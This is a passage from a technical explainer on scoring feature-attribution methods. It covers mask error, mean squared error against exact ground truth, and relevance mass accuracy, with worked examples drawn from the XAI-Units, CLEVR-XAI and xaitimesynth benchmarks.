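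In a two-class example, the weights are (2, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3), and the input is x = (1, 1, 2). The third feature is common, so the mask is (1, 1, 0). The logits are 2 + 0 + 6 = 8 and 0 + 1 + 6 = 7, and the first class has a probability of 0.731. Without the third feature, the logits are 2 and 1, and the probability is still 0.731.

With two classes, the gradient of p₁ with respect to a feature is p₁(1 − p₁) times the difference between the feature's two weights. Here p₁(1 − p₁) is about 0.197, and the differences are 2, −1 and 0. Multiplying each gradient by the feature's value gives the first row below. The other rows use a baseline of zeros, where each class has a probability of 0.5.

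| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 0.393 | −0.197 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.462 | −0.231 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.421 | −0.190 | 0 |
| Feature ablation | 0.462 | −0.150 | 0 |

All four methods have a mask error of 0 on this example, although they disagree about the first two features.

An ordinary mean squared error is misleading if it treats the mask as exact attributions. XAI-Units stores the mask under "ground_truth_attribute", the same name that other datasets use for exact attributions. The default metric accounts for the difference, but the general wrapper in XAI-Units' *metrics* also accepts PyTorch's unmodified mean squared error. Using that to compare the input-times-gradient attributions with the mask would give ((0.393 − 1)² + (−0.197 − 1)² + 0²) / 3, or about 0.60. Nearly all of that error comes from treating the 1s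 as correct attributions, when they only mean "relevant".

Two settings in the package can also make the mask wrong. One switches off the softmax layer, so the output is the logits, and the third feature in the example adds 6 to each of them. The other lets users supply their own weights, which can make a feature contribute equally to only some of the classes. Suppose there are three classes, the other features leave all their logits at 0, and the last feature has weights of 3, 3 and 0. Changing it from 0 to 1 moves the probabilities from one third each to about 0.488, 0.488 and 0.024. The first two classes remain equally likely, but both become more likely than before, and the third becomes less likely. Feature ablation would correctly attribute 0.155 of the first class's probability to this feature, but 0.024 would be counted as error if the mask still marked the feature with 0.

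### Seven methods on the uncertainty model

Lee and colleagues generated data with ten input features and split it into 2,600 training, 400 validation and 1,000 test examples. They ran five trials with different random initialisations. They used the handcrafted network and also trained a ReLU network with three hidden layers of 100 units each. The handcrafted network classified every test example correctly, and the trained networks averaged 0.944 accuracy. The attribution methods came from Captum, an open-source library for PyTorch. They ran two versions of LIME, one with ordinary linear regression and one with lasso, which penalises large coefficients and sets many small ones to zero.

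| Method | Handcrafted network | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 62.915 ± 80.537 | 0.002 ± 0.000 |
| Input times gradient | 0.000 ± 0.000 | 0.005 ± 0.001 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 ± 0.000 | 0.006 ± 0.002 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 ± 0.000 | 0.007 ± 0.002 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 ± 0.000 | 0.001 ± 0.000 |
| LIME, linear regression | 0.000 ± 0.000 | 0.004 ± 0.001 |
| LIME, lasso | 0.000 ± 0.000 | 0.001 ± 0.000 |

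The first number in each cell is the mean mask error over the five trials and the second is the standard deviation between trials.

Six of the seven methods score 0.000 on the handcrafted network. For input times gradient, Integrated Gradients and Shapley value sampling, the proof above implies an exact zero, so the result mainly confirms that the software works. The result is more informative for KernelSHAP and LIME, whose sampling could have left small coefficients on the common features. Their scores may not be exactly zero, since 0.000 means only that the mask error is below 0.0005, which allows a typical attribution of about 0.02, or two percentage points of probability.

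DeepLIFT's mask error of 62.915 is far too large to come from rounding. Feature ablation and exact Shapley values record changes in probability or averages of them, and a probability cannot change by more than 1, so their mask error on this target cannot exceed 1. DeepLIFT has no such limit, because large positive and negative contributions can cancel in its total. Still, its typical attribution to a feature with no effect was about 7.9 (the square root of its mask error), which is reason enough to inspect the software. Lee and colleagues traced the problem to a normalisation step that Captum applied in the wrong place.

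The standard deviation of that score is larger than its mean. Because mask error cannot be negative, the five scores must be very uneven. The largest of several non-negative numbers is at least the sum of their squares divided by their sum, which the published mean and standard deviation put at about 145. At least one trial must therefore have scored 145 or more, and the other four can have averaged no more than about 42. Scores of 5, 10, 20, 80 and 200, for example, would have a mean of 63 and a standard deviation of 82. Reading "62.915 ± 80.537" as a range would give an impossible lower end of about −18. With only five trials, printing all five scores would be clearer.

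### Why a correct score can be above zero

No method scores 0.000 on the trained networks. Lee and colleagues expected higher attribution errors there because an imperfect network may not match the ground truth. But in that case part of the measured error comes from the network, so even a method that describes the network correctly should have a nonzero error.

The mask marks the common features as having no effect on the probabilities, which is true only if their effects on all the logits are exactly equal. Training does not enforce this equality. The weights start at random values and change to reduce the loss on 2,600 examples, and small differences between the classes can remain because they barely worsen the predictions.

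In the two-class example, suppose training had given the third feature weights of 3.05 and 2.95 instead of 3 and 3. The logits at x = (1, 1, 2) are then 8.1 and 6.9, and the probability of the first class is 0.769. Setting the third feature to zero returns it to 0.731. Feature ablation attributes 0.037 to the feature, and input times gradient attributes 0.036. Both attributions are correct by their methods' definitions, and both have a mask error of about 0.001 on this example. The unequal weights would change the predicted class only if the logits from the other features were within 0.2 of each other.

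A network with hidden layers is even less likely to make the effects equal. A common feature reaches each logit through many hidden units, and different units are active for different inputs, so the effects have to match across all the units for every input. The trained networks had a test accuracy of 0.944, so they had evidently learned a somewhat different function from the one the mask describes.

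A score on a trained network therefore mixes the network's real use of the common features with the method's mistakes. If t is the correct attribution under the method's own definition and e is the method's error, the squared attribution is

(t + e)² = t² + 2te + e².

For a perfect method, e is zero and only t² remains. The middle term can be negative, so a method that understates a real effect can score better than one that reports it accurately. This may partly explain why the lasso form of LIME scored 0.001 and the linear form 0.004. Lasso sets small coefficients to zero whether they come from sampling noise or from a small effect in the network.

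Comparing methods can sometimes show how much of the score is error. KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling estimate the same values when they use the same baseline, so the networks' use of the common features should add the same amount to both scores. But KernelSHAP scored 0.007 and Shapley value sampling 0.001, so most of KernelSHAP's score is probably sampling error. Shapley value sampling gives little attribution to a feature with little effect, whatever the order of the features. KernelSHAP solves for all the coefficients together, and with too few samples it can include part of another feature's effect in a common feature's coefficient. KernelSHAP scored 0.000 on the handcrafted network, which is consistent with this explanation only if the trained networks are harder to approximate with a linear regression. That seems likely, given their three non-linear layers.

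The replacement test from the previous section is a more direct check. If the largest change in probability it finds is 0.05, the square of a correct ablation or Shapley attribution is at most 0.0025. A score of 0.007 would then come largely from approximation, but a score of 0.001 could come entirely from correct attributions.

The choice of class can matter too. On the handcrafted network, common features affect no class, so every choice gives the same result. On a trained network with two classes, the two probabilities sum to 1, so the gradients for one class are those for the other with the sign reversed, a difference that squaring removes. With three or more classes, a common feature may shift probability between the first two and leave the third almost unchanged, so its attribution depends on which class the user explains. According to XAI-Units' *Quickstart*, users can choose the true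 label, the predicted class or a fixed class for all examples. Scores are comparable only if they use the same rule for choosing the class.

### Units and scale

Mask error is in squared units of the target. For a probability, a score of 0.0025 corresponds to a typical attribution of 0.05, or five percentage points. For a model that predicts house prices in thousands of pounds, the same score corresponds to £50. If that model predicted in pounds instead, every attribution would be 1,000 times larger and the mask error a million times larger, although the explanations would be no worse. So there is no general threshold for a good score, and comparing scores between models with different targets means little. The scale can differ even between classifiers, because gradients of a probability shrink when the model is nearly certain.

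Taking the square root puts the score in the units of the target. In the three-example table at the start, the root mean square is √0.025, or about 0.158. For the trained uncertainty networks, scores of 0.001 and 0.007 become roughly 0.03 and 0.08, which are easier to read as changes in probability. Taking the root does not change how the methods rank on a single set of examples.

The root has to come after the averaging. The XAI-Units walkthrough includes a calculation that it describes as a root mean squared error, but the calculation sums the squared errors over the features and takes the root of that sum for each example. With ten features, each result is √10, or about 3.2, times the root mean square for that example. The same calculation on the two irrelevant features in the opening table gives 0.141, 0.2 and 0.3, which average 0.214 instead of 0.158.

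Some software rescales the attributions first. The Python library tint, for example, normalises them by default before it computes a mean squared error. Rescaling removes the units, but it can distort the mask error if it moves zero. For example, mapping the attributions (0.393, −0.197, 0) to the range from 0 to 1 gives (1, 0, 0.333), so a common feature that had correctly received zero now adds 0.111 to the score. Dividing by the largest absolute value instead gives (1, −0.5, 0), which keeps zero in place but makes the score depend on the attributions of the relevant features.

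### A few large attributions

Squaring gives large attributions more than proportional weight. The documentation of climpred, a Python package for assessing climate forecasts, illustrates this with temperatures. One error of 2°C counts as much as two errors of 1°C in the mean absolute error, but twice as much in the mean squared error.

Suppose we apply two attribution methods to a regression model with one irrelevant feature and 1,000 test examples. The first gives the feature an attribution of 0.1 on every example. The second gives it zero on 999 examples and 4 on the remaining one.

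| Summary of the attributions | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Mask error | 0.01 | 0.016 |
| Root mean square | 0.1 | 0.126 |
| Mean absolute value | 0.1 | 0.004 |
| Median absolute value | 0.1 | 0 |

The second method has the higher mask error, even though it is exactly right on all but one example. It is better than the first by both mean absolute value and median. The appropriate summary depends on the use. If a single badly wrong explanation could lead a doctor to the wrong treatment, it is reasonable to weight large errors heavily, as squaring does. If the large value comes from dividing by a number close to zero, it can hide the method's usual behavior, which a median describes better. But the median would stay at 0 even if the second method gave the feature enormous attributions on 499 of the 1,000 examples. Reporting the median together with the maximum or a high percentile,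 such as the 99th, would reveal these large attributions.

It also helps to look at the examples behind a high score. The XAI-Units pipeline can store the best- and worst-scoring examples for each combination of method, model and metric, along with their inputs and attributions. If the worst examples share an unusual input, the method may fail only on such inputs, but if they resemble the rest, the error is probably general.

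Averaging over features can hide a problem, just as averaging over examples can. If one of 100 irrelevant features always receives an attribution of 0.5 and the others receive 0, the mask error is only 0.0025, although it is 0.25 for that one feature. Computing the score separately for each irrelevant feature takes no extra work, since the squared attributions have already been computed, and it shows which entry in the mask to test again on the model.

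## Mask error and mean squared error against ground truth

When a benchmark supplies exact attributions, one can score the relevant features as well as the irrelevant ones. The usual score is the mean squared error (MSE). Write gₙᵢ for the ground-truth attribution of feature i on example n, and d for the total number of features. Then

MSE = (1 / (N·d)) · Σₙ Σᵢ (aₙᵢ − gₙᵢ)².

Split the inner sum into the irrelevant features, C, and the relevant features, R. If the ground truth is zero on every irrelevant feature, each term for C is just aₙᵢ², and over all examples these terms add up to N·|C| times the mask error. With E for the mean squared error on the relevant features alone,

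MSE = (|C| / d) · mask error + (|R| / d) · E.

Mask error is therefore one part of MSE, weighted by the fraction of features that are irrelevant. Only the other part, E, depends on the size, sign and order of the relevant features' attributions. The linear model from the start, with ground truth (3, −2, 0, 0), shows how much mask error and MSE can differ.

| Attributions | What is wrong | Mask error | E | MSE |
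|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −2, 0.5, −0.5) | Irrelevant features receive something | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| (−2, 3, 0, 0) | Relevant features swapped | 0 | 25 | 12.5 |
| (−3, 2, 0, 0) | Signs reversed | 0 | 26 | 13 |
| (0.3, −0.2, 0, 0) | One tenth of the right size | 0 | 5.265 | 2.633 |

The first row has the worst mask error but the best MSE. It is much more useful than the second row for finding which feature raised the output, even though the second row has a perfect mask error. Attributing zero to every feature also gives a perfect mask error.

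MSE also has a weakness, because its weights depend on how many irrelevant features the dataset has. Suppose we add more irrelevant features to the linear model. One method gives every irrelevant feature 0.5 and gets the relevant features right, while another gives every irrelevant feature zero but swaps the attributions of the relevant features. The swap contributes 50/d to the second method's MSE, which shrinks as d grows, while the first method's MSE approaches 0.25. Beyond 202 features, the second method has the lower MSE. Reporting mask error and E separately avoids this problem and takes no extra work once the ground truth is available.

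Since E cannot be negative, the decomposition also implies that mask error is at most d/|C| times the MSE. With ten features, one of which is irrelevant, an MSE of 0.001 means a mask error of at most 0.01. A low mask error, however, does not limit the MSE.

All of this requires the mask and the ground truth to agree. In the sensor model, they disagree about the suppressor x₂ if the ground truth comes from ablation and the mask comes from the label. A method that gives x₂ its ground-truth attribution of −x₂ then has an MSE of zero but a positive mask error.

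### Exact attributions need a rule

Computing MSE requires a correct value for every feature, which depends on choices not determined by the model, such as the baseline. With a baseline of one half, the correct attributions for the linear model were (1.5, −1, 0, 0). If the benchmark computed its ground truth with a baseline of zeros, these attributions would have an MSE of 0.8125, but their mask error would still be 0.

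The basic rule in XAI-Units is ablation to zero. Write M(x) for the model's output and x₋ᵢ for the input with feature i set to zero. The ground truth for feature i is

gᵢ = M(x) − M(x₋ᵢ).

For a weighted sum, the ground truth for each feature is its weight times its value. In a ten-feature example from the XAI-Units walkthrough, the first feature has a value of −1.1258 and a ground truth of 1.0742, so its weight is about −0.95. The ten ground-truth values add up to the model's output of −0.808, apart from rounding. This ground truth is uncontroversial because each feature's effect in a weighted sum is the same whatever the others are, and every rule that uses the same baseline gives the same answer.

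The rule has to change when features depend on one another. The logical AND and OR units take 1 for true and −1 for false, so zero is not a valid input. Lee and colleagues instead compare the input with one that reverses the output, and divide the change equally among the features that differ. If an AND of four features is true, making all four false changes the output from 1 to −1, so each feature receives 2/4 = 0.5. Scoring each feature by flipping it alone would give each one 2, because a single false feature also brings the output to −1. For longer Boolean formulas, Lee and colleagues give no exact attributions because they found it difficult to define a reference input.

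### When one feature sets another's weight

The interaction dataset is the clearest case of a contestable ground truth. Each pair in it has a continuous feature x and a categorical feature c, which is 0 or 1. The weight on x is w₁ when c = 0 and w₂ when c = 1. Lee and colleagues give the example of a credit score in which the importance of a client's salary depends on whether the client is old or young.

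Ablation now needs an order. XAI-Units removes x first and c second:

g_x = M(x, c) − M(0, c), g_c = M(0, c) − M(0, 0).

At c = 1, the output is w₂x. If we remove x first, the output goes to zero, so x receives w₂x. Removing c then changes nothing, so c receives zero. If we remove c first, the output changes from w₂x to w₁x, so c receives (w₂ − w₁)x and x receives w₁x. The Shapley value averages over the two orders, which gives x(w₁ + w₂)/2 to x and x(w₂ − w₁)/2 to c.

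With w₁ = 1, w₂ = 3, x = 2 and c = 1, the output is 6 and the attributions are as follows.

| Rule | x | c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove x, then c (XAI-Units) | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Remove c, then x | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Shapley value | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Remove each feature alone | 6 | 4 | 10 |

Exact Shapley values have an MSE of (2² + 2²)/2 = 4 against the XAI-Units ground truth on this pair. Feature ablation, which removes one feature at a time, has an MSE of 8, even though the ground truth also comes from ablation.

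Lee and colleagues tested the methods on this dataset and on one with conflicting features, discussed below. These are the mean MSEs over five trials.

| Method | Interacting, handcrafted | Interacting, trained | Conflicting, handcrafted | Conflicting, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.084 | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.089 | 0.175 | 0.061 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.073 | 0.074 | 0.055 | 0.068 |
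| KernelSHAP | 0.128 | 0.131 | 0.470 | 0.574 |

On the handcrafted interaction networks, Integrated Gradients scores 0.000 and Shapley value sampling 0.073. The formulas suggest that most of the 0.073 comes from the choice of order, so the higher score doesn't necessarily mean that Shapley sampling handles interactions worse. This is an inference, not a finding by Lee and colleagues, but the size of the effect can be checked.

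At c = 0 the Shapley value and the ground truth agree. At c = 1 they differ by x(w₂ − w₁)/2 on each feature of the pair, so the squared differences sum to x²(w₂ − w₁)²/2. By default, XAI-Units' *datagenerator.interacting_features* generates four features in two pairs, with c equal to 0 half the time and weights ranging from −1 to 1. If the weights are uniform on that range and x has a variance of 1, the average of (w₂ − w₁)² is 2/3 and each pair adds 1/6 to the expected summed squared error. Exact Shapley values would then have an expected MSE of (2/6)/4, or about 0.083. In the walkthrough's run on this dataset, Shapley sampling had an MSE of 0.069.

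The experiment in the table used ten features. Two interacting pairs among them would give a score of about 0.033, and five pairs about 0.083. The standard deviation between trials was 0.067, nearly as large as the score itself, as expected if the score depends on the randomly drawn weights. So a perfect implementation of the Shapley value would probably also score near 0.07, and more sampling would not bring it to zero. KernelSHAP's higher score of 0.128 probably does include a good deal of sampling error, like its score on the trained uncertainty networks.

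### Why Integrated Gradients matches the rule

Integrated Gradients does not remove features in any order, so its perfect score needs an explanation. It seems to come from the way the network is wired. XAI-Units' *model.interaction_features* describes linear layers with ReLU units whose weights enhance or cancel a feature's influence. For positive x below 100, one function of this kind is

M(x, c) = w₁x + (w₂ − w₁)·(x − ReLU(x − 100c)).

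When c = 0, the bracket is x − x = 0 and the weight is w₁. When c = 1, the ReLU is off, the bracket is x, and the weight is w₂. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (x, 1), both features grow in proportion, so x − 100c stays negative and the ReLU stays off. The gradient along the line is therefore w₂ for x and 0 for c, so Integrated Gradients returns w₂x for x and 0 for c, as the XAI-Units rule does.

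Now take the smoother function

M(x, c) = w₁x + (w₂ − w₁)·x·c.

The second function gives the same outputs as the first at c = 0 and c = 1, the only values of c in the data. But its gradient for x rises steadily from w₁ to w₂ along the line, and its gradient for c rises from zero to (w₂ − w₁)x. Their averages give attributions of x(w₁ + w₂)/2 for x and x(w₂ − w₁)/2 for c, the same as the Shapley value. In the numerical example, Integrated Gradients gives (6, 0) on the first function and (4, 2) on the second. The Shapley value gives (4, 2) on both because it uses only the outputs at c = 0 and c = 1.

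This would explain the results on the trained networks. The MSE of Integrated Gradients rises from 0.000 on the handcrafted networks to 0.084 on the trained ones, close to that of Shapley sampling, which moves only from 0.073 to 0.074. If the trained networks had simply learned the wrong weights, Shapley sampling should have lost accuracy too. More likely, they respond gradually to values of c between 0 and 1, which they were not trained on, and this affects the Integrated Gradients attributions. The method's perfect score on the handcrafted networks would then be partly a coincidence, because their particular wiring happens to suit one order of removal.

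### The opposite order for conflicting features

The conflicting-features dataset contains cancellation features, each of which cancels the contribution of a continuous feature when it is 1. Lee and colleagues compare this to a model of a patient's risk of death, in which a normal temperature lowers the predicted risk unless the patient has recently taken a fever-reducing drug.

If the cancellation is complete, this is an interaction with w₂ = 0, but here XAI-Units removes c first and x second. Suppose w₁ = 3, x = 2 and c = 1, so the output is 0. Removing c raises the output to 6, so c receives −6. Removing x then returns the output to 0, so x receives 6. In the reverse order, which XAI-Units uses for interacting features, both would receive 0.

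Scoring conflicting features by the rule for interacting ones would have reversed a published result. On the handcrafted networks, the conflict pushes the gradients in the hidden layer to zero, so gradient-based methods give both features zero attribution. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT score 0.175, which Lee and colleagues attribute to an inherent limitation of gradient-based methods. In the simple example, the attributions (0, 0) are entirely wrong by the rule for conflicting features but exactly right by the rule for interacting ones.

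Shapley values give 3 and −3, halfway between. Each is off by 3, while the gradient-based methods are off by 6, so their squared error should be a quarter as large. The ratio of the reported scores, 0.055 and 0.175, is about a third, which is close enough to a quarter given sampling error and the spread between trials.

There is still a case for the order that Lee and colleagues chose, because it favors attributions that reveal conflicts. A doctor who sees (6, −6) can tell that the temperature would have counted if the drug had not cancelled it, while a doctor who sees (0, 0) learns nothing about the drug. But the same reasoning applies to interactions, where the XAI-Units rule hides the categorical feature's effect. In the credit example, age gets an attribution of zero even when it has tripled the weight on salary.

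### A zero in the ground truth does not prove irrelevance

A feature with a ground truth of zero can still affect the output, so exact attributions cannot be turned into a mask by marking every such feature as irrelevant. In the interaction example, the ground truth for c is zero at c = 1, yet changing c to 0 lowers the output from 6 to 2. A mask built this way would mark c as irrelevant, and the Shapley attribution of 2 would give a mask error of 4, although it correctly reflects an effect of c on the output.

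Features at their baseline value cause the same problem more often. In a weighted sum, a feature whose value is 0 has a ground truth of 0 however large its weight. XAI-Units includes a dataset for features whose value of zero carries meaning, which Lee and colleagues call pertinent negatives. Their example is a heart rate of 0, which means the patient's heart has stopped, and they write that a method should ideally give it a non-zero attribution. But their formula defines the ground truth by setting the feature to 0, which changes nothing when the feature is already 0, so its ground truth is 0. A mask derived from that value would mark the heart rate as irrelevant.

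Under the ablation rule, a functionally irrelevant feature always has a ground-truth attribution of zero, because removing it never changes the output, whatever order the features are removed in. But a ground truth of zero doesn't prove that a feature is irrelevant, because it describes one example relative to one baseline, while irrelevance must hold for all values of the feature and all settings of the others.

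### The ground truth has to belong to the model

A ground truth can follow an accepted rule and still describe a model other than the one being explained. This seems to happen in the XAI-Units walkthrough, where DeepLIFT, KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling all have an MSE of 52.81 on pertinent negatives. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the same three methods scored 0.000 on the handcrafted networks for this dataset.

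Three different methods are unlikely to make the same large mistake. The ground truth stored with the data probably describes networks with different weights from those under test, because the walkthrough builds three networks in advance, two of them with altered weight settings, and then generates the data separately with other random seeds. A fourth method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the output backwards through the layers, had an MSE of only 6.22, but this is not evidence for the method if the ground truth is for the wrong networks.

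The problem is milder with trained networks. In the same walkthrough, a small network learns a weighted sum of ten features. The errors below, as in the walkthrough, are square roots of summed squares, not root mean squares.

| Method | Handcrafted network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 0.000 | 0.281 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.251 |
| LIME | 0.231 | 0.245 |

LIME is clearly the worst on the handcrafted network and narrowly the best on the trained one. Both columns use the weights of the original sum as the ground truth. Like mask error, MSE penalizes a method for accurately describing how the trained network departs from the intended one, but MSE also counts departures on the relevant features.

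### Error against a mask of zeros and ones

Some software computes an MSE without exact attributions by comparing each attribution with the mask itself. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) presents a Python package that generates time series with a distinctive pattern in a known window and records the window as a mask. The package's metrics include the MSE and the mean absolute error (MAE) between the attributions and this mask.

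Irrelevant features contribute their squared attributions to this MSE, as they do to mask error. Each relevant feature contributes (aₙᵢ − 1)², so the score is zero only if every relevant feature also receives an attribution of exactly 1. Nothing in a mask justifies using 1 as the target, as the calculation for the uncertainty model showed.

xaitimesynth's guide, *Evaluation Metrics for Feature Attributions*, recommends these errors to users who want attributions to match the mask exactly, and advises normalising the attributions to the range 0 to 1 first. The scores then depend on the rescaling method. For the linear model, the attributions (3, 3, 1, 1) differ from the correct ones in having the wrong sign on x₂ and nonzero values on both irrelevant features.

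| Attributions | Rescaling | Result | MSE against the mask | MAE against the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −2, 0, 0) | Lowest to 0, highest to 1 | (1, 0, 0.4, 0.4) | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| (3, 3, 1, 1) | Lowest to 0, highest to 1 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (3, −2, 0, 0) | Absolute value, divided by the largest | (1, 0.67, 0, 0) | 0.028 | 0.083 |
| (3, 3, 1, 1) | Absolute value, divided by the largest | (1, 1, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.056 | 0.167 |

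Before any rescaling, the correct attributions have a mask error of 0 and the wrong ones have a mask error of 1. With the first kind of rescaling, the wrong attributions get a perfect score and the correct ones do badly. With the second, the correct ones do better, but their error is still above zero because x₁ contributes more than x₂.

Requiring equal attributions is harder to justify for time series. In Baer's example dataset, each series has 100 time steps and the pattern occupies 30 of them. In one class the pattern is a pulse, strong in the middle and weak at the ends, and the peak alone may be enough for a classifier. If the classifier uses only six steps, and a method correctly gives 1 to those six and 0 to the rest, the other 24 steps of the pattern count as errors and the MSE is 0.24. Giving 0.3 to all 100 steps yields a lower MSE of 0.21, even though it doesn't show where the pattern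 is.

Baer describes these scores as measures of overlap between attributions and the mask, and they are usable for that purpose if everyone rescales in the same way. They shouldn't be compared with an MSE against exact attributions, which measures distance from a stated contribution.

### Choosing between the two

MSE is the better test when people already accept the rule behind the ground truth. There is little dispute about the correct attributions for a weighted sum with an agreed baseline, and MSE will catch swapped features, reversed signs and wrong sizes. It is also the right score for checking software against its specification. To test a Shapley sampler, for example, one can compute exact Shapley values by running the model on every combination of present and absent features, which takes 1,024 runs per example with ten features. An error then means that the sampler is inaccurate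 or faulty, regardless of the order of removal.

When features interact, the MSE between methods that define attribution differently reflects both mistakes and differences in definition. Computing the ground truth in both orders would show how much a ranking depends on the choice of order. If Integrated Gradients ranks ahead in one order and behind in the other, as it would on the simple pair in which c cancels x, the ranking is no basis for choosing a method.

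Mask error is the better choice when one can establish only which features are irrelevant, because a feature the network never uses has a ground truth of zero in either order of removal.

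## Measuring the share of attribution on relevant features

Mask error and MSE both carry the units of the target, which makes scores hard to compare between models. Several related metrics avoid this by measuring what share of the attribution falls on the relevant features. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, introduced the version that later benchmarks took up, and a journal published their work in 2022. They call it relevance mass accuracy. Write sᵢ for a non-negative score on feature i and R for the set of relevant features. Then

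mass accuracy = Σ_{i∈R} sᵢ / Σᵢ sᵢ.

The result is 1 if all the attribution is on relevant features and 0 if none is. For the attributions (3, −2, 0.5, −0.5), with the first two features relevant, the absolute values give (3 + 2) / 6 = 0.833.

The same quantity goes by several names. Clark and colleagues call it importance mass accuracy and apply it to absolute attributions. Lee and colleagues call the default score on their image datasets mask proportion, and also use absolute values. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) report the false positive attribution rate in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*. This rate is 1 minus mass accuracy, so lower is better. In GECOBench, Wilming and colleagues apply mass accuracy to sentences, with the gendered words as the relevant features. XAI-Units' mask proportion for text has a similar name to the image version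 but a different formula, which can give negative scores.

### Signs and colour channels

Attributions can be positive or negative, so computing the share requires converting them to non-negative scores first. The result depends on the conversion, as the same four attributions show.

| Conversion | Scores | Mass accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, −2, 0.5, −0.5) | 1.000 |
| Absolute value | (3, 2, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.833 |
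| Positive part | (3, 0, 0.5, 0) | 0.857 |
| Square | (9, 4, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.963 |

The signed version gives a perfect score to an imperfect explanation because the errors on the two irrelevant features cancel. It also isn't a true share, because it can exceed 1. If the irrelevant features received −0.5 and −0.25, the total would be 0.25 and the ratio would be 4. Keeping only the positive part avoids such results but ignores negative errors. For example, the score would stay at 0.857 if the last attribution were −5.

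Squaring raises the score when the largest attributions are on relevant features and lowers it when they aren't. It also ties mass accuracy to mask error. With C for the set of irrelevant features, a single example has

1 − mass accuracy = |C| · mask error / Σᵢ aᵢ².

In the example, the mask error is 0.25 and the squares add up to 13.5, so the right-hand side is 0.5 / 13.5 = 0.037, which matches 1 − 0.963. The false positive attribution rate on squared attributions is therefore mask error with the scale divided out.

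Most methods give each pixel of a colour image three attributions, one each for red, green and blue, which must then be combined. Arras and colleagues call this pooling, and it can be done in several ways. If a pixel's attributions are 2, −2 and 1, adding them gives 1, taking the largest absolute value gives 2, adding their squares gives 9, and adding the squares of only the positive values gives 5. Researchers had not agreed on a rule, so Arras and colleagues tried ten and reported the best result for each method and metric. For mass accuracy, the best rule generally involved squares, so their mass accuracy scores are mostly shares of squared attribution and shouldn't be compared directly with the shares of absolute attribution in XAI-TRIS or XAI-Units.

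### Scale, empty maps and mask size

Multiplying every attribution by the same positive number leaves a share unchanged. The attributions (0.3, −0.2, 0.05, −0.05) also score 0.833, although their mask error is a hundred times smaller than before. A share therefore doesn't depend on the attributions' units, but it also doesn't show whether an error is serious or negligible. The attributions (0.001, 0.001, 0.003, 0.003), on an example where the output barely differs from the baseline output, have a mass accuracy of only 0.25, while (3, −2, 1, 1) scores 0.714. The small attributions have a far better mask error, at 0.000009 against 1.

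If every attribution is zero, the share is 0/0, which is undefined. An all-zero attribution can be correct, for example when the input equals the baseline, but it can also be a failure. Grad-CAM, a method that builds a coarse map from a network's last convolutional layer, produced all-zero maps for some CLEVR-XAI images, and Arras and colleagues excluded those maps. Excluding them can raise a method's average score. If a method produced all-zero maps for 20 of 100 images and scored 0.5 on the others, its average would be 0.5 with those maps excluded and 0.4 if they counted as zero. Papers should report how many maps they excluded.

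Averaging over images also needs care, because different methods can give very different results. Suppose one image has a total attribution of 100, of which 90 is on relevant pixels, and another has a total of 1, of which 0.1 is on relevant pixels. The mean of the two shares is (0.9 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.5, but pooling the images by dividing their summed relevant attribution by their summed total gives 90.1 / 101, or about 0.89. The mean weights the two images equally, while the pooled ratio depends almost entirely on the image with the larger attributions.

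Mass accuracy also depends on the size of the mask. A uniform map, which gives every feature the same score, puts |R|/d of its attribution on the relevant features, where d is the number of features. The pictures in CLEVR-XAI have 128 × 128 = 16,384 pixels. A mask of the one object a question is about has 428 pixels on average, and a mask of all the objects in the picture has 2,654. A uniform map would therefore score about 0.03 with the first mask and 0.16 with the second. Grad-CAM scored 0.09 with the first, more than three times the uniform score, and 0.32 with the second, about twice the uniform score.

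One can rescale a score m to (m − u) / (1 − u), where u is the uniform score, so that a uniform map gets 0 and a perfect one still gets 1. For Grad-CAM this gives 0.07 and 0.19, the opposite order from the ratios. No correction makes scores on different masks fully comparable, so it is best to print the uniform score next to the result.

Small choices about a mask's border matter for the same reason. By default, XAI-Units adds a three-pixel contour around the foreground shape to avoid penalizing methods that respond to edges. For a 32-by-32-pixel square, this enlarges the mask by 41%, from 1,024 to 1,444 pixels. A grid of images avoids some of this variation. Lee and colleagues mention metrics that Fresz and colleagues (2024) based on two-by-two grids, where each image takes up a quarter of the input.

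### Ranks, single pixels and distances

Some metrics use only the order of the scores. If K is the number of relevant features, relevance rank accuracy takes the K features with the highest scores and reports what fraction of them are relevant:

rank accuracy = |top K ∩ R| / |R|, with K = |R|.

Clark and colleagues use the name "precision" for the same calculation on absolute attributions. Other researchers choose K separately, for instance K = 10, and measure the fraction of the top K features that are relevant. The pointing game checks only whether the single highest-scoring pixel lies inside the object, and the final score is the fraction of images where it does. Arras and colleagues note the known flaw that always pointing to the centre does well on ordinary photographs, because the object is often in the middle.

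Three maps of 100 pixels, of which 10 are relevant, show how far these metrics can diverge.

| Map | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | Pointing game | Mask error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: five relevant pixels get 1, the other five 0, and each irrelevant pixel 0.001 | 0.98 | 0.5 | Hit | 0.000001 |
| B: all relevant pixels get 1, one irrelevant pixel 10, and the rest 0 | 0.50 | 0.9 | Miss | 1.11 |
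| C: relevant pixels get 2 and irrelevant pixels 1 | 0.18 | 1.0 | Hit | 1 |

Map A has nearly perfect mass accuracy, but half of its top ten pixels are irrelevant, because five relevant pixels have zero attribution and rank below irrelevant pixels with tiny errors. If the model uses only five of the relevant pixels, the map is an excellent explanation and rank accuracy understates its quality. Map B has a large attribution on one irrelevant pixel, which halves the mass accuracy but barely affects the ranking. Map C ranks every relevant pixel above every irrelevant one but still puts 82% of its attribution on irrelevant pixels.

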